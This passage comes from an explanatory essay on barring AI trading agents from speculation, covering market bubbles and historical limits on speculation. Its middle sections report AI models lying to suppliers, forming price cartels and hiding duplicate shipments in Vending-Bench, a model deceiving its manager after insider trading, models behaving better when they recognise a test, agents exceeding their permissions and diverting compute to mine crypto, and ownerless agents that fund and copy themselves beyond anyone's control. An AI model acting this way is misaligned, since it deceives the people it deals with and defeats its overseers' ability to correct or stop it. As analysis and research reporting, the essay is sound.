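The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value. If they all forecast 200, the price is about 193. An agent earned nothing for a forecast that missed the price by more than 7, so even an agent that had correctly calculated the asset's value as 60 had to forecast close to what the others did to get paid.

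Of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested, some kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles much as people do. A bubble counted only if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In markets that mixed models, the same combination could lead to a price of 60 in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. A bubble sometimes formed even though most of the agents ran on models that didn't produce bubbles by themselves.

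The advanced models did little to stabilize the market. When the market contained only advanced models, they forecast the fundamental value, but when other agents followed trends, they began to do the same. This could earn them more at the expense of simpler models and make prices more volatile.

Earlier experiments were more reassuring. According to Saxena and colleagues, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people are. But the markets in those experiments were less varied. None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, and model versions differ so much that we can't assume the results apply to those models.

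Using the same model doesn't guarantee herding either. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put AI investors in a fund that has to sell assets at a loss if too many withdraw early, so each investor has more reason to withdraw if it expects the others to. When the fund was in middling condition, theory allowed either everyone or no one to withdraw. Q-learning investors all followed the same cut-off, but language models with identical prompts reached different conclusions about what the others would do, and only some withdrew.

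When the fund's investment could default, Q-learning investors withdrew too often even from healthy funds, because a few bad experiences had discouraged them from staying. Language models worked out the average return and behaved much as before. However, they acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, because this led them to similar beliefs about the other investors. How alike agents act therefore depends on their information as well as on the model.

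Central banks are studying the question. On 4 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced *Project Logos*. Its Innovation Hub is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios in it, and the researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know what makes agents act alike, whether acting alike amplifies stress, and which interventions help. The announcement contained no results.

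### Would a bar make markets steadier?

For now, AI agents probably trade too little to destabilise a large market. In April, Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the British Parliament that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that endangered the financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She reported in *Agents of change* (2026) that, by the end of June, trading firms were still mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research.

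Ordinary customers' agents trade, but all the trades by Robinhood's agents so far add up to very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of American shares that change hands in a day. Agents could still move the share price of a small company or the price of a memecoin. Trading algorithms that learn from experience are a separate matter, because Dou and colleagues report that leading hedge funds and trading firms are increasingly adopting them.

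If agents do come to trade much more, a bar on speculation would still leave some of the risk of a crash, because hedging can start one too. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official report, by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to a large fund that was hedging its shares. The fund's program sold about $4.1 billion of index futures, at a pace that depended on trading volume and not on price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts among themselves. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

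*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Prices began to recover after a five-second trading halt. Even the full bar would have allowed an AI agent to make the fund's sales, because they reduced a risk the fund already had.

A bar could also remove the speculators who would stop a crash by buying when hedgers all want to sell. The customer whose agent buys $100 of stock after each 2% drop does this on a small scale. If she means to resell quickly, the full bar would forbid her agent's purchases while allowing other agents to sell as a hedge. But speculators help only if they disagree with the sellers and have money left, so a thousand leveraged agents with the same opinion would not help.

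Supporters of a bar can reply that hedging, unlike speculation, is limited by the size of the risk being hedged. Farmers can't hedge more corn than they expect to grow. In the token example, agents with twice the holdings and the same leverage would have had to sell twice as much in the first round. A bar would keep agents' positions closer to the size of existing risks, which should reduce forced selling.

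This advantage is real but smaller than it seems. Existing risks are enormous, and the flash crash began with a hedge that was within the limit. The limit also only restricts the size of a position, so it doesn't slow the selling. Speculators' positions are limited too, by their money multiplied by the leverage they can get. Lowering the maximum leverage from five to two would cut the first forced sale in the example by three quarters, without anyone having to decide which trades are speculative.

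The middle bar would address herding better than forced selling. It would stop open-mandate agents, which are the most likely to act alike. But it would still allow instructed agents, including those of customers who choose to borrow five times their money or tell their agents to sell everything after a 5% fall. If enough customers give that selling instruction, they will create a feedback loop.

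Collusion also gives the middle bar some support, because a learning algorithm told only to maximise profit has an open mandate. The narrow bar wouldn't apply to it, since the firm that runs it is its principal. But both kinds of collusion in Dou and colleagues' experiment weakened as the number of informed speculators grew. If a bar covered customers' agents but exempted professional firms, or if some firms evaded it, the remaining speculators would face fewer informed competitors and might find it easier to collude.

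## Profit-seeking agents that run without oversight

A trading algorithm that learns to collude still belongs to a firm, which keeps the profits and can switch it off. A different worry concerns agents that nobody is supervising. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want, and speculation might give such a system money of its own. As an argument for a bar, the worry goes like this:

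1. A goal of making money has no natural stopping point. An agent told to buy a plane ticket is done once it has the ticket, but an agent told to make money can always make more.
2. Money buys computing power and services, which help with almost any goal.
3. Speculation is open to an agent that has no customers, reputation or legal identity.
4. Therefore, an unsupervised agent that is free to speculate can gain resources that nobody intended it to have.

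The argument relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that money makes nearly every final goal easier to reach, so agents with different final goals may all start to collect it. They imagine an agent that trades cryptocurrency in the ordinary way, spends the profit on computing power, and uses that power for cyberattacks. The agent would look like any other trader until the attacks began.

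METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has checked whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Marino and Juels presume METR did so because a model that copies itself onto new machines has to pay for them.

### How well the steps hold up

A principal can easily give her agent the stopping point it lacks, for example by telling it to turn $2,000 into $2,500 by June and then sell everything. She should choose the target herself, because the models that Lee and colleagues tested often raised targets they had set themselves.

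A profit goal doesn't always lead to constant activity either. On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, published the results of a real-money trial of its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and ran them for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All fifteen lost money. Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it did so little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, sold nothing, and turned customers away because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally.

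But Astra held back because activity was likely to lose money. An agent with the same goal that expected a profit would have a reason to carry on. The claim about stopping points therefore seems right for agents that are good at making money, though few are so far.

An agent can use its money only if someone will sell to it. The companies behind the strongest models run them on their own servers and can cut off any customer. An agent could avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but someone would still have to rent it a computer. Marino and Juels point out that a supplier may sell through a program that accepts payment from anyone, so the supplier may never learn that the customer is an AI.

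The realistic danger from a modest trading profit is that an unwanted agent keeps running for a long time, perhaps in several copies. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of having GPT-6 Sol manage a simulated vending machine for a simulated year at $104. At that price, $10,000 would pay for almost a hundred such years, but it wouldn't come close to paying for the training of a leading model.

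Speculation suits an agent without a legal identity better than ordinary business does. Andon Labs gave the businesses in its real-money trial bank accounts and debit cards, but the models still ran into forms that asked for personal details. Faisal reports that Neon twice entered a made-up birth date. Fable refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. An agent needs only the key to a wallet with some money in it to swap one token for another on a blockchain.

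An ownerless agent also needs to make money from speculation. If it did as badly as the typical memecoin agent in Barton and colleagues' study, it would soon be unable to pay for the computer it runs on.

However, the typical result can be misleading if there are many such agents. Suppose 1,000 ownerless agents start with $100 each and repeatedly bet everything they have, double or nothing, at fair odds. After ten rounds, about one will have $102,400 and the rest will have nothing. On average the group makes no money, but one agent ends up with about a thousand times what it started with, through luck alone. Trading fees would worsen the odds without changing the pattern. A vending machine can't produce gains like that, so speculation does add to the danger.

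An agent could also get money by asking for donations, selling its own tokens, cheating people or stealing. A bar on speculation would remove only one of its options, although speculation is one of the few legal ones.

The argument barely applies to an agent that can't spend its profits. At Coinbase, for example, any profit stays in the customer's account. An open-mandate agent becomes a concern when its principal lets it move money out of the account and then stops monitoring it.

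### What agents do when told to maximise profit

The argument so far leaves open whether an agent told to make money would do things its principal wouldn't approve of. There is now a good deal of evidence on this, most of it about agents running vending machines.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row unable to pay. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

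This is a merchant's ordinary business, not speculation.

In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models wrote under pseudonyms in one set of games.

In September 2026, Andon Labs reported a comparison of three new models with two earlier ones. The balances are averages from games each model played alone. The conduct was observed in both versions of the test.

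| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
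| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

The models' results are respectable but not superhuman. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what the best model made.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Some cases clearly met this standard. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a rival supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the rival matched the price. In another game, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought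 from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

Grok 4.7 used the same trick on a smaller scale, claiming that a wholesaler charged $2.45 when it charged $2.55. It also wrote a standing policy in its notes not to tell suppliers when they had sent duplicate shipments. A human shop manager who did this could expect to get in trouble, especially if the policy was in writing.

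Price-fixing by Claude models fell and then rose again across releases. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It had also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in a set of internal business simulations. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

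Collusion didn't always last. In a test last summer, three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 to take their customers, which still left it a margin of 64 cents a bottle (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

None of the three newest models in the table colluded. But GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra never lied. A customer therefore can't assume that a company's next model will behave as well as its last, or that two models from the same family will behave alike.

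Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, which had joined cartels. But Astra told no lies and earned more than any other model. Good conduct probably reduces earnings when a model isn't very good at business, because faking a quote is an easy substitute for finding a better supplier. It doesn't seem to limit what a capable model can earn.

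A model may also behave differently in a simulation if it recognises that it is in one. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, while being tested in Vending-Bench, recalled the research paper about the test, including that a formula set how each product's sales respond to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

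Recognising a test can also make a model look more honest than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that tempt models to cheat on a task. In one, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on a single test, but it suggests that good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence about models that can tell they are in one. Bad behaviour is ambiguous as well, since a model may treat cheating a fictional supplier as part of a game.

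The real-money trial is useful for this reason, and the misconduct there was milder. Besides inventing birth dates, Neon promised customers things it did not yet have. But the trial lasted only three days, and its rules prohibited cold outreach and required easy refunds, which removed some incentives for misconduct.

### Dishonesty under pressure, from trading to advertising

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known early experiment of this kind. They had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for a simulated firm that badly needed better results, then gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4's manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable, but GPT-4 often bought shares based on the tip and usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade.

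GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models vary widely in how they respond to pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This result and Astra's honesty towards suppliers are good evidence that a hard goal doesn't inevitably make a model dishonest. GPT-6 Sol's behaviour shows that developers don't yet prevent such dishonesty reliably.

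Training can cause dishonesty too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings:

| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

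The worst result was for social media, where disinformation almost tripled while attention rose slightly. The increases appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. If training agents on profits has the same effect, a customer won't be able to fix it by adding "be honest" to her prompt. The audiences were simulated, though, and training for sales or votes may have different effects from training for portfolio returns.

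Apart from GPT-4 in the insider-trading experiment, these models all ran businesses, wrote advertisements or campaigned for votes and attention, which even the full bar would have allowed. A bar would also have added little in GPT-4's case, because insider trading is already illegal. The trouble seems to come from rewarding a model for profit or popularity, whether or not it speculates.

Speculation may offer fewer chances to lie than ordinary business. An agent that buys $100 of shares at the market price has no supplier to mislead and no customer to refuse a refund. It could still spread false rumours about the company after buying, but an agent that runs a shop deals with people all day. If a bar on speculation pushed profit-seeking agents into commerce, they could deceive more people.

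### Agents that nobody owns

Misconduct is easier to correct when someone can switch the agent off. Banks help with this in the ordinary financial system because they have to know who their customers are and can freeze accounts and reverse payments. Cryptocurrency exists on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep. No single company or government can freeze an account or reverse a payment on a typical blockchain.

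Marino and Juels discuss an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by starting a pyramid scheme. It uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. They sort the resulting harms into three kinds:

- Autonomy means that it may be impossible to stop the agent or undo what it has done. The pyramid scheme could go on attracting victims after the agent itself was gone, because nobody can delete the contract.
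- Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, or to tell whether a person or an AI is behind it. The agent could then start another.
- Automaticity means that strangers can do business with the agent without trusting it, because the contract guarantees payment. In the most lurid version of the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then posts a reward for killing them.

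Most of the harms that Marino and Juels list are already crimes, including fraud, theft, bribery and market manipulation. They treat speculation mainly as a source of funds: an agent might begin with innocent trading or staking, then use the money to pay for something worse. A bar on that first stage would have to stop a great many harmless trades to catch the few that finance harm. It would also be hardest to apply to the agents it was meant for, because nobody can identify them.

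The idea that no one can stop an agent's money is also somewhat exaggerated, as Marino and Juels acknowledge. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so investigators can sometimes trace payments. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, and some smart contracts contain an "escape hatch" that lets people change them. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars can check their customers' identities. An agent could try to use careless exchanges or services that mix many people's coins, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it needed to buy things.

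An agent can become ownerless even if it never plans to escape and nobody abandons it. Agents can create other agents, and Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025) worry in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* that investigators may be unable to find the person who started the chain. It may also be hard to apply the law to the software itself. They discuss an American appeals court ruling on Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. The court found that the service's unchangeable smart contracts ran independently and were nobody's property, so the US Treasury couldn't blacklist them under its sanctions power.

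Some developers deliberately make agents independent. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. If the key to the agent's wallet exists only there, no person can spend or take the agent's money. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between two projects, ElizaOS and Oasis, that lets developers set up such agents. IC3, a cryptocurrency research initiative to which Juels belongs, used the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" in a June 2026 review. The term slightly overstates the independence of an agent on a rented computer, because the computer's owner can still unplug it. To keep running after that, the agent would need copies on other computers and money to pay for them.

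Spore.fun is an attempt to make agents earn that money. A research paper quoted in *ode to tunnel vision* describes it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents" in which they must fend for themselves. Spore.fun's developers hope for something like evolution, with agents that support and copy themselves on a blockchain.

This set-up weakens one objection to the misalignment argument, that a careful principal can give her agent a stopping point. If agents have to pay for their own computers, those that stop making money disappear. After a while, most of the remaining agents will be ones that keep making money, even if nobody gave them that goal. The same process would favour agents that cheat, if cheating is profitable and nobody catches them.

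### What has happened so far

Terminal of Truths, the most famous rich agent, got its money from a gift rather than from trading. It was a chatbot with an account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. Fodouop and Ndiaye recount that it promoted an invented religion, wrote about its suffering, and asked its followers for money so that it could "escape". An anonymous developer created a memecoin called GOAT in honour of the religion and sent the chatbot millions of the tokens. The chatbot promoted the coin, the price rose sharply, and by late 2024 its holdings were worth over $1 million.

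None of the three bars would clearly have prevented this. The chatbot received the tokens as a gift, so it didn't take on price risk by buying them. A rule against promoting an asset one holds might have helped. It is also doubtful that the agent had no owner, and Fodouop and Ndiaye themselves describe the gains as going to the agent "or its owner".

Another project from that time, ai16z, was closer to speculation. Holders of its token could suggest investments, but an AI agent made all the decisions. The project's market value rose from about $20 million in November 2024 to almost $1.8 billion by the end of December. That figure reflects what buyers would pay for the token, not how well the agent invested.

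Estimates of how many such agents exist are unreliable. Marino and Juels cite a 2024 estimate that as many as 1 million AI agents were using blockchains. But Fodouop and Ndiaye, writing in January 2025, attribute a figure of 10,000 agents to the investment firm VanEck and give 1 million as a prediction for the end of 2025, so the larger number may have begun as a forecast. The figure of a trillion agents by 2040 is certainly a forecast, and it comes from the head of Tether, a stablecoin issuer that would benefit from such growth.

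Researchers have also reported that an agent in training diverted some of its computing power to mine cryptocurrency. This supports the idea that an agent may start making money as a means to another goal, but mining isn't speculation either.

There seems to be no documented case of an ownerless agent that has supported itself for long by speculating. The real-money trial suggests that even the best models still struggle to support themselves. The fifteen businesses took in $825.91 from twelve sales and together lost $2,742, and Faisal notes that this excludes the cost of running the models. But the businesses had only 77 hours to find customers, and the best model's score in Vending-Bench has been rising by about $822 a month, according to Andon Labs. An agent that can't cover its expenses in 2026 might well be able to in 2028. The narrow bar is therefore a precaution against something that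 hasn't happened yet, and it would do little harm, because few people rely on ownerless agents.

### The case for letting AI own property

Some people think AI systems should be allowed to have more money. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts, and sue people who wrong them. They mean future systems with goals of their own, and their main concern is human safety.

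Such a system would have reason to expect people to switch it off or retrain it, and people would have reason to expect the system to resist. Each side might then do best by striking first. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| What the two sides do | Result without trade | Result with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 7 each |
| One attacks and the other holds back | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
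| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, the two sides face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both attack and get 1 each, although they would have had 4 each if neither had attacked.

Trade makes peace more valuable. An AI might do medical research in return for computing time, and both sides would gain each time they repeated the deal. But the AI has no reason to agree if people can take back the computing time whenever they like, so it needs property rights and contracts that a court will enforce. If these deals raise the value of peace from 4 to 7, a side that expects the other to keep the peace does better by keeping it too.

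Trade gives both sides a reason to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will, because a side that expects an attack would still attack. The argument also depends on how much an AI could gain by force. If a more capable system could get 8 by attacking, trade that raises the value of peace to 7 would no longer be enough to deter it. Cooperation would be least secure when AI was most powerful, unless people still had a lot to offer it.

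Property rights also seem to conflict with the misalignment argument, because an AI that may keep its earnings can gather the resources that the argument warns about. A defender can answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so a court could fine it or make it pay damages. The AI would also have a reason to register under its own name, since the anonymous owner of a wallet can't sue anyone. This would make people safer only if the AI stood to lose more by breaking the law than it could gain, and nobody can test that on today's agents.

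Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't depend on AIs having a right to speculate. In it, trade keeps the peace because both sides gain, whereas a bet on the price of wheat gives one side only what the other loses. An AI could sell its work, keep the payment and buy computing time without making such a bet. It might want to hedge, for example by fixing the price of next year's computing time, but even the full bar allows hedging.

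Saving is harder to accommodate, because a strict test of speculation would forbid an AI from putting its savings in an index fund. An AI that planned to run for decades would have the same reasons as a person to invest, since its savings would lose value to inflation if it could hold only cash. These investments would also benefit people, because companies could raise money from AI savers. If AI systems came to own a large part of the world's wealth, keeping all of it out of the stock market would remove much of the trade that is supposed to keep the peace.

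Someone who accepts the case for AI property could therefore still support the narrow bar, as long as it exempted diversified funds. An AI with property rights would count as ownerless because it has no principal, even though it could answer for its own debts. The bar would keep it from making leveraged bets or buying memecoins, but the AI could still earn, spend, hedge and save.

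## What earlier limits on speculation did

Governments have restricted speculation by people many times. Each rule needed some way to tell speculation from other trading, as a bar on AI agents would. Economists have measured how several of these rules affected markets.

### Bets that courts refused to enforce

Suppose two men agree in January to trade 1,000 bushels of wheat in May at $1 a bushel. In May wheat costs $1.10, so the seller pays the buyer $100 and no wheat changes hands. This is a difference contract, in which the parties settle only the difference between two prices. In nineteenth-century England and America, anyone could make such a deal, but the courts wouldn't make the loser pay.

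The law professor Lynn Stout traced the history of this rule in *Why the Law Hates Speculators* (1999). In her account, courts enforced hedgers' contracts but not those of people who were only betting. Judges usually told the two apart by asking whether the parties had intended to deliver the goods.

It was hard to establish whether the parties to a contract intended delivery. One treatise on contracts, in a section called *Evidence Of Intention That There Shall Be No Actual Delivery*, calls it "somewhat troublesome" to say what should happen when both sides expected to settle in cash but never agreed to. It quotes a Massachusetts court's answer that the contract was valid as long as either side had the right to demand delivery, even if both privately planned not to. Two speculators could therefore protect their contract with a clause giving one of them that right. The Supreme Court made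 such contracts easier still to defend in *Clews v. Jamieson* (1901), by holding that anyone who called a sale a cover for a bet had to prove it.

Speculators also moved to organised exchanges, whose clearing houses made sure winners got paid without going to court. People with less money went to bucket shops, which took bets on prices without buying or selling anything. *Bryant and Another v. Western Union Tel. Co* (Circuit Court, D. Kentucky, 1883) describes one. Its customers put down a deposit and "bought" or "sold" grain at the latest price from the Chicago Board of Trade, always for delivery in one of the next two months. The shop took the other side of every deal. Customers had to top up their deposits when the price moved against them, and the shop didn't have to warn them.

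Several states outlawed bucket shops in the 1880s, but the shops survived for decades. The Board of Trade tried to cut off their access to its price quotations, which they needed to operate. In *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.* (1905), one of the shops replied that the Board's own members were making pretend sales too. No grain changed hands in at least three quarters of the trades in the grain pit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Board owned its quotations even if the members' sales were pretend. Justice Holmes added that members who cancelled their trades against each other could still have a serious business purpose, and he called speculation by competent people "the self-adjustment of society to the probable". According to *Financial History* (2018), bucket shops had faded away by about 1915. Losing the quotations seems to have hurt them more than the state bans did.

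Nobody has measured how much speculation the rule against difference contracts prevented. Congress exempted most large traders' private derivatives from the rule in 2000, and by the BIS's count the face value of such contracts grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to more than $600 trillion by mid-2008. But the market was already growing fast in the 1990s, so the change in the law can't explain all of the growth.

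### Banning onion futures

The American ban on onion futures avoided the problem of intent by applying to everyone. In 1955 two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, bought up nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then used futures to bet that the price would fall, and flooded the market. By March 1956 a 50-pound bag of onions cost 10 cents, less than the price of the empty bag.

The Commodity Exchange Authority, a predecessor of the CFTC, first recommended limits on the size of speculative positions, and these took effect in September 1956. Growers still blamed speculators for low prices, and in 1958 Congress passed a complete ban, which took effect in 1959. Growers could still agree on a price privately with a buyer in advance, but they could no longer hedge on an exchange.

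The ban on onion futures was supposed to make prices steadier. The economist Roger Gray found that prices in the months when growers sell onions from storage varied much less in the years of active futures trading than in the years before or after, according to *Onions, Oil, Speculators, Congress* (Giberson, 2009). *Trading in Onion Futures*, a later study by Jesse for the Department of Agriculture, found no difference between the three periods.

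The two studies disagree about whether futures trading helped, but neither found that the ban helped. The evidence is limited because it covers only one crop. Weather and storage methods also changed over those decades, and no similar crop had its futures banned partway through the period for comparison. Even so, the ban is still in force. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the legal definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and cinema box-office receipts.

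### The Volcker Rule

Most American economists and regulators once saw no reason to stop two willing investors from betting against each other, as Andrews (2015) recounts. The 2008 financial crisis changed that view, and in 2010 Congress adopted the Volcker Rule, which forbids banks from trading with their own money for short-term profit, known as proprietary trading. The government insures bank deposits, so taxpayers might have to pay if a bank's bets went wrong.

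Under the detailed regulations, which took effect in 2014, a trade was proprietary if the bank made it mainly to resell soon or to profit from short-term price changes. Because purpose is hard to observe, regulators presumed that any position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show otherwise. Market making, hedging, trading in US government bonds and a few other activities were exempt.

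The exemptions caused most of the arguments. A market maker could hold only as many bonds as its customers were likely to want in the near term. But that limit depended on a forecast, and a trader who expected a bond's price to rise had an incentive to forecast strong demand.

Hedging was just as hard to distinguish from speculation. In 2012, before the regulations were final, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that it had described as a hedge for the rest of the bank. Regulators responded by requiring banks to tie each hedge to specific risks.

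Amendments in 2019 made the rule looser and much less dependent on purpose. Regulators reversed the presumption, so a position the bank keeps for 60 days or more is presumed not to be proprietary. Banks with large trading operations no longer have to apply the purpose test and instead use the definition of a trading position from the bank capital rules. A market maker that stays within its own internal risk limits can generally presume it is complying. Further amendments in 2020 let banks invest in more kinds of outside funds, such as venture capital funds.

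Some of the trading moved to other firms. In 2010 the investment firm KKR hired a team of Goldman Sachs's proprietary traders, and Morgan Stanley later spun off one of its trading groups as a separate company. This was arguably a success, because the aim was to keep such bets out of insured banks. It is less clear whether the banks became safer. Keppo and Korte (2018), in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, found that the banks most affected by the rule cut their trading more than others did, but their overall risk didn't fall. Some seem to have hedged less and taken more risk in the trading they kept.

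The rule probably also made some bonds harder to sell. *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) examines bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating. Many insurers and funds have to sell such bonds quickly, which is when they most need a dealer. Compared with other bonds, selling these moved their prices about as much after the rule took effect as it had during the financial crisis. Dealers not covered by the rule did more business, but not enough to replace the banks.

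In *Regulation and Market Liquidity*, Trebbi and Xiao (2019) looked for lasting breaks in many measures of bond liquidity around the dates of the new regulations and, more reassuringly, found no general deterioration. The two results are compatible, because a market can work well on ordinary days and still work badly when everyone wants to sell. How the market works under that selling pressure matters more when judging a rule meant to make the financial system safer.

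### Bans on betting against banks and governments

In September 2008, as bank shares collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission banned most short sales of nearly 1,000 financial companies' shares for about three weeks. Regulators in many other countries imposed their own bans. The American ban exempted market makers but not ordinary hedgers, so an investor who owned a bank's bonds couldn't short its shares to reduce his risk.

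Countries banned short selling of different shares on different dates, so Beber and Pagano (2013) could compare restricted shares with unrestricted ones. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* covers more than 16,000 shares in 30 countries. The bans made shares more expensive to trade, especially those of small companies, and slowed the effect of bad news on prices. The bans didn't hold prices up, except possibly for American financial companies.

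Even that exception is doubtful, because the US government announced its bank rescue plan at almost the same time as the ban. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that short selling of the larger companies fell by about 77%, but that the ban seemed to have no effect on share prices. Christopher Cox, then chair of the SEC, said afterwards that the ban's costs seemed to outweigh its benefits and that he didn't think the SEC would do the same again.

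Regulators may have banned short sales of the weakest banks, which would have done badly anyway. Beber, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tried to allow for this in *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability* by matching banks under a ban with similar banks elsewhere. The banks under a ban still became more volatile and more likely to default.

Traders seem to have made little use of options to get round the American ban on short selling, although they could have used them to bet on a fall. Grundy, Lim and Verwijmeren (2012), in *Do Option Markets Undo Restrictions on Short Sales?*, found that trading in options on the affected shares fell. Dealers who sell such options normally protect themselves by shorting the shares, and many raised their prices when this became difficult. A ban can therefore affect other products that depend on the trade it forbids.

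The European Union was more selective when it restricted credit default swaps on its members' government debt. Since November 2012, nobody may buy protection against, say, an Italian default without owning Italian bonds or something else that would lose value if Italy got into trouble. This is close to the insurable-interest rule for life insurance. Other assets qualify if their price has had a correlation of at least 70% with the government's bonds over the past year. Shares in an Italian bank can often pass this test, and their holder can then buy protection in proportion to what he owns. Market makers are exempt.

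The test is more precise than asking about intentions, but correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so more people can qualify as hedgers just when the authorities are most worried about speculation. Someone who wants to bet against Italy can also still sell Italian bond futures short or buy protection against the default of an Italian bank.

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2013 found no good case for the ban and noted signs that the swaps had become harder to trade. But a few months before the ban began, the European Central Bank had promised to do whatever it took to save the euro. That promise calmed the bond markets and reduced demand for protection, so the ban's own effect is hard to isolate.

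### Taxing trades

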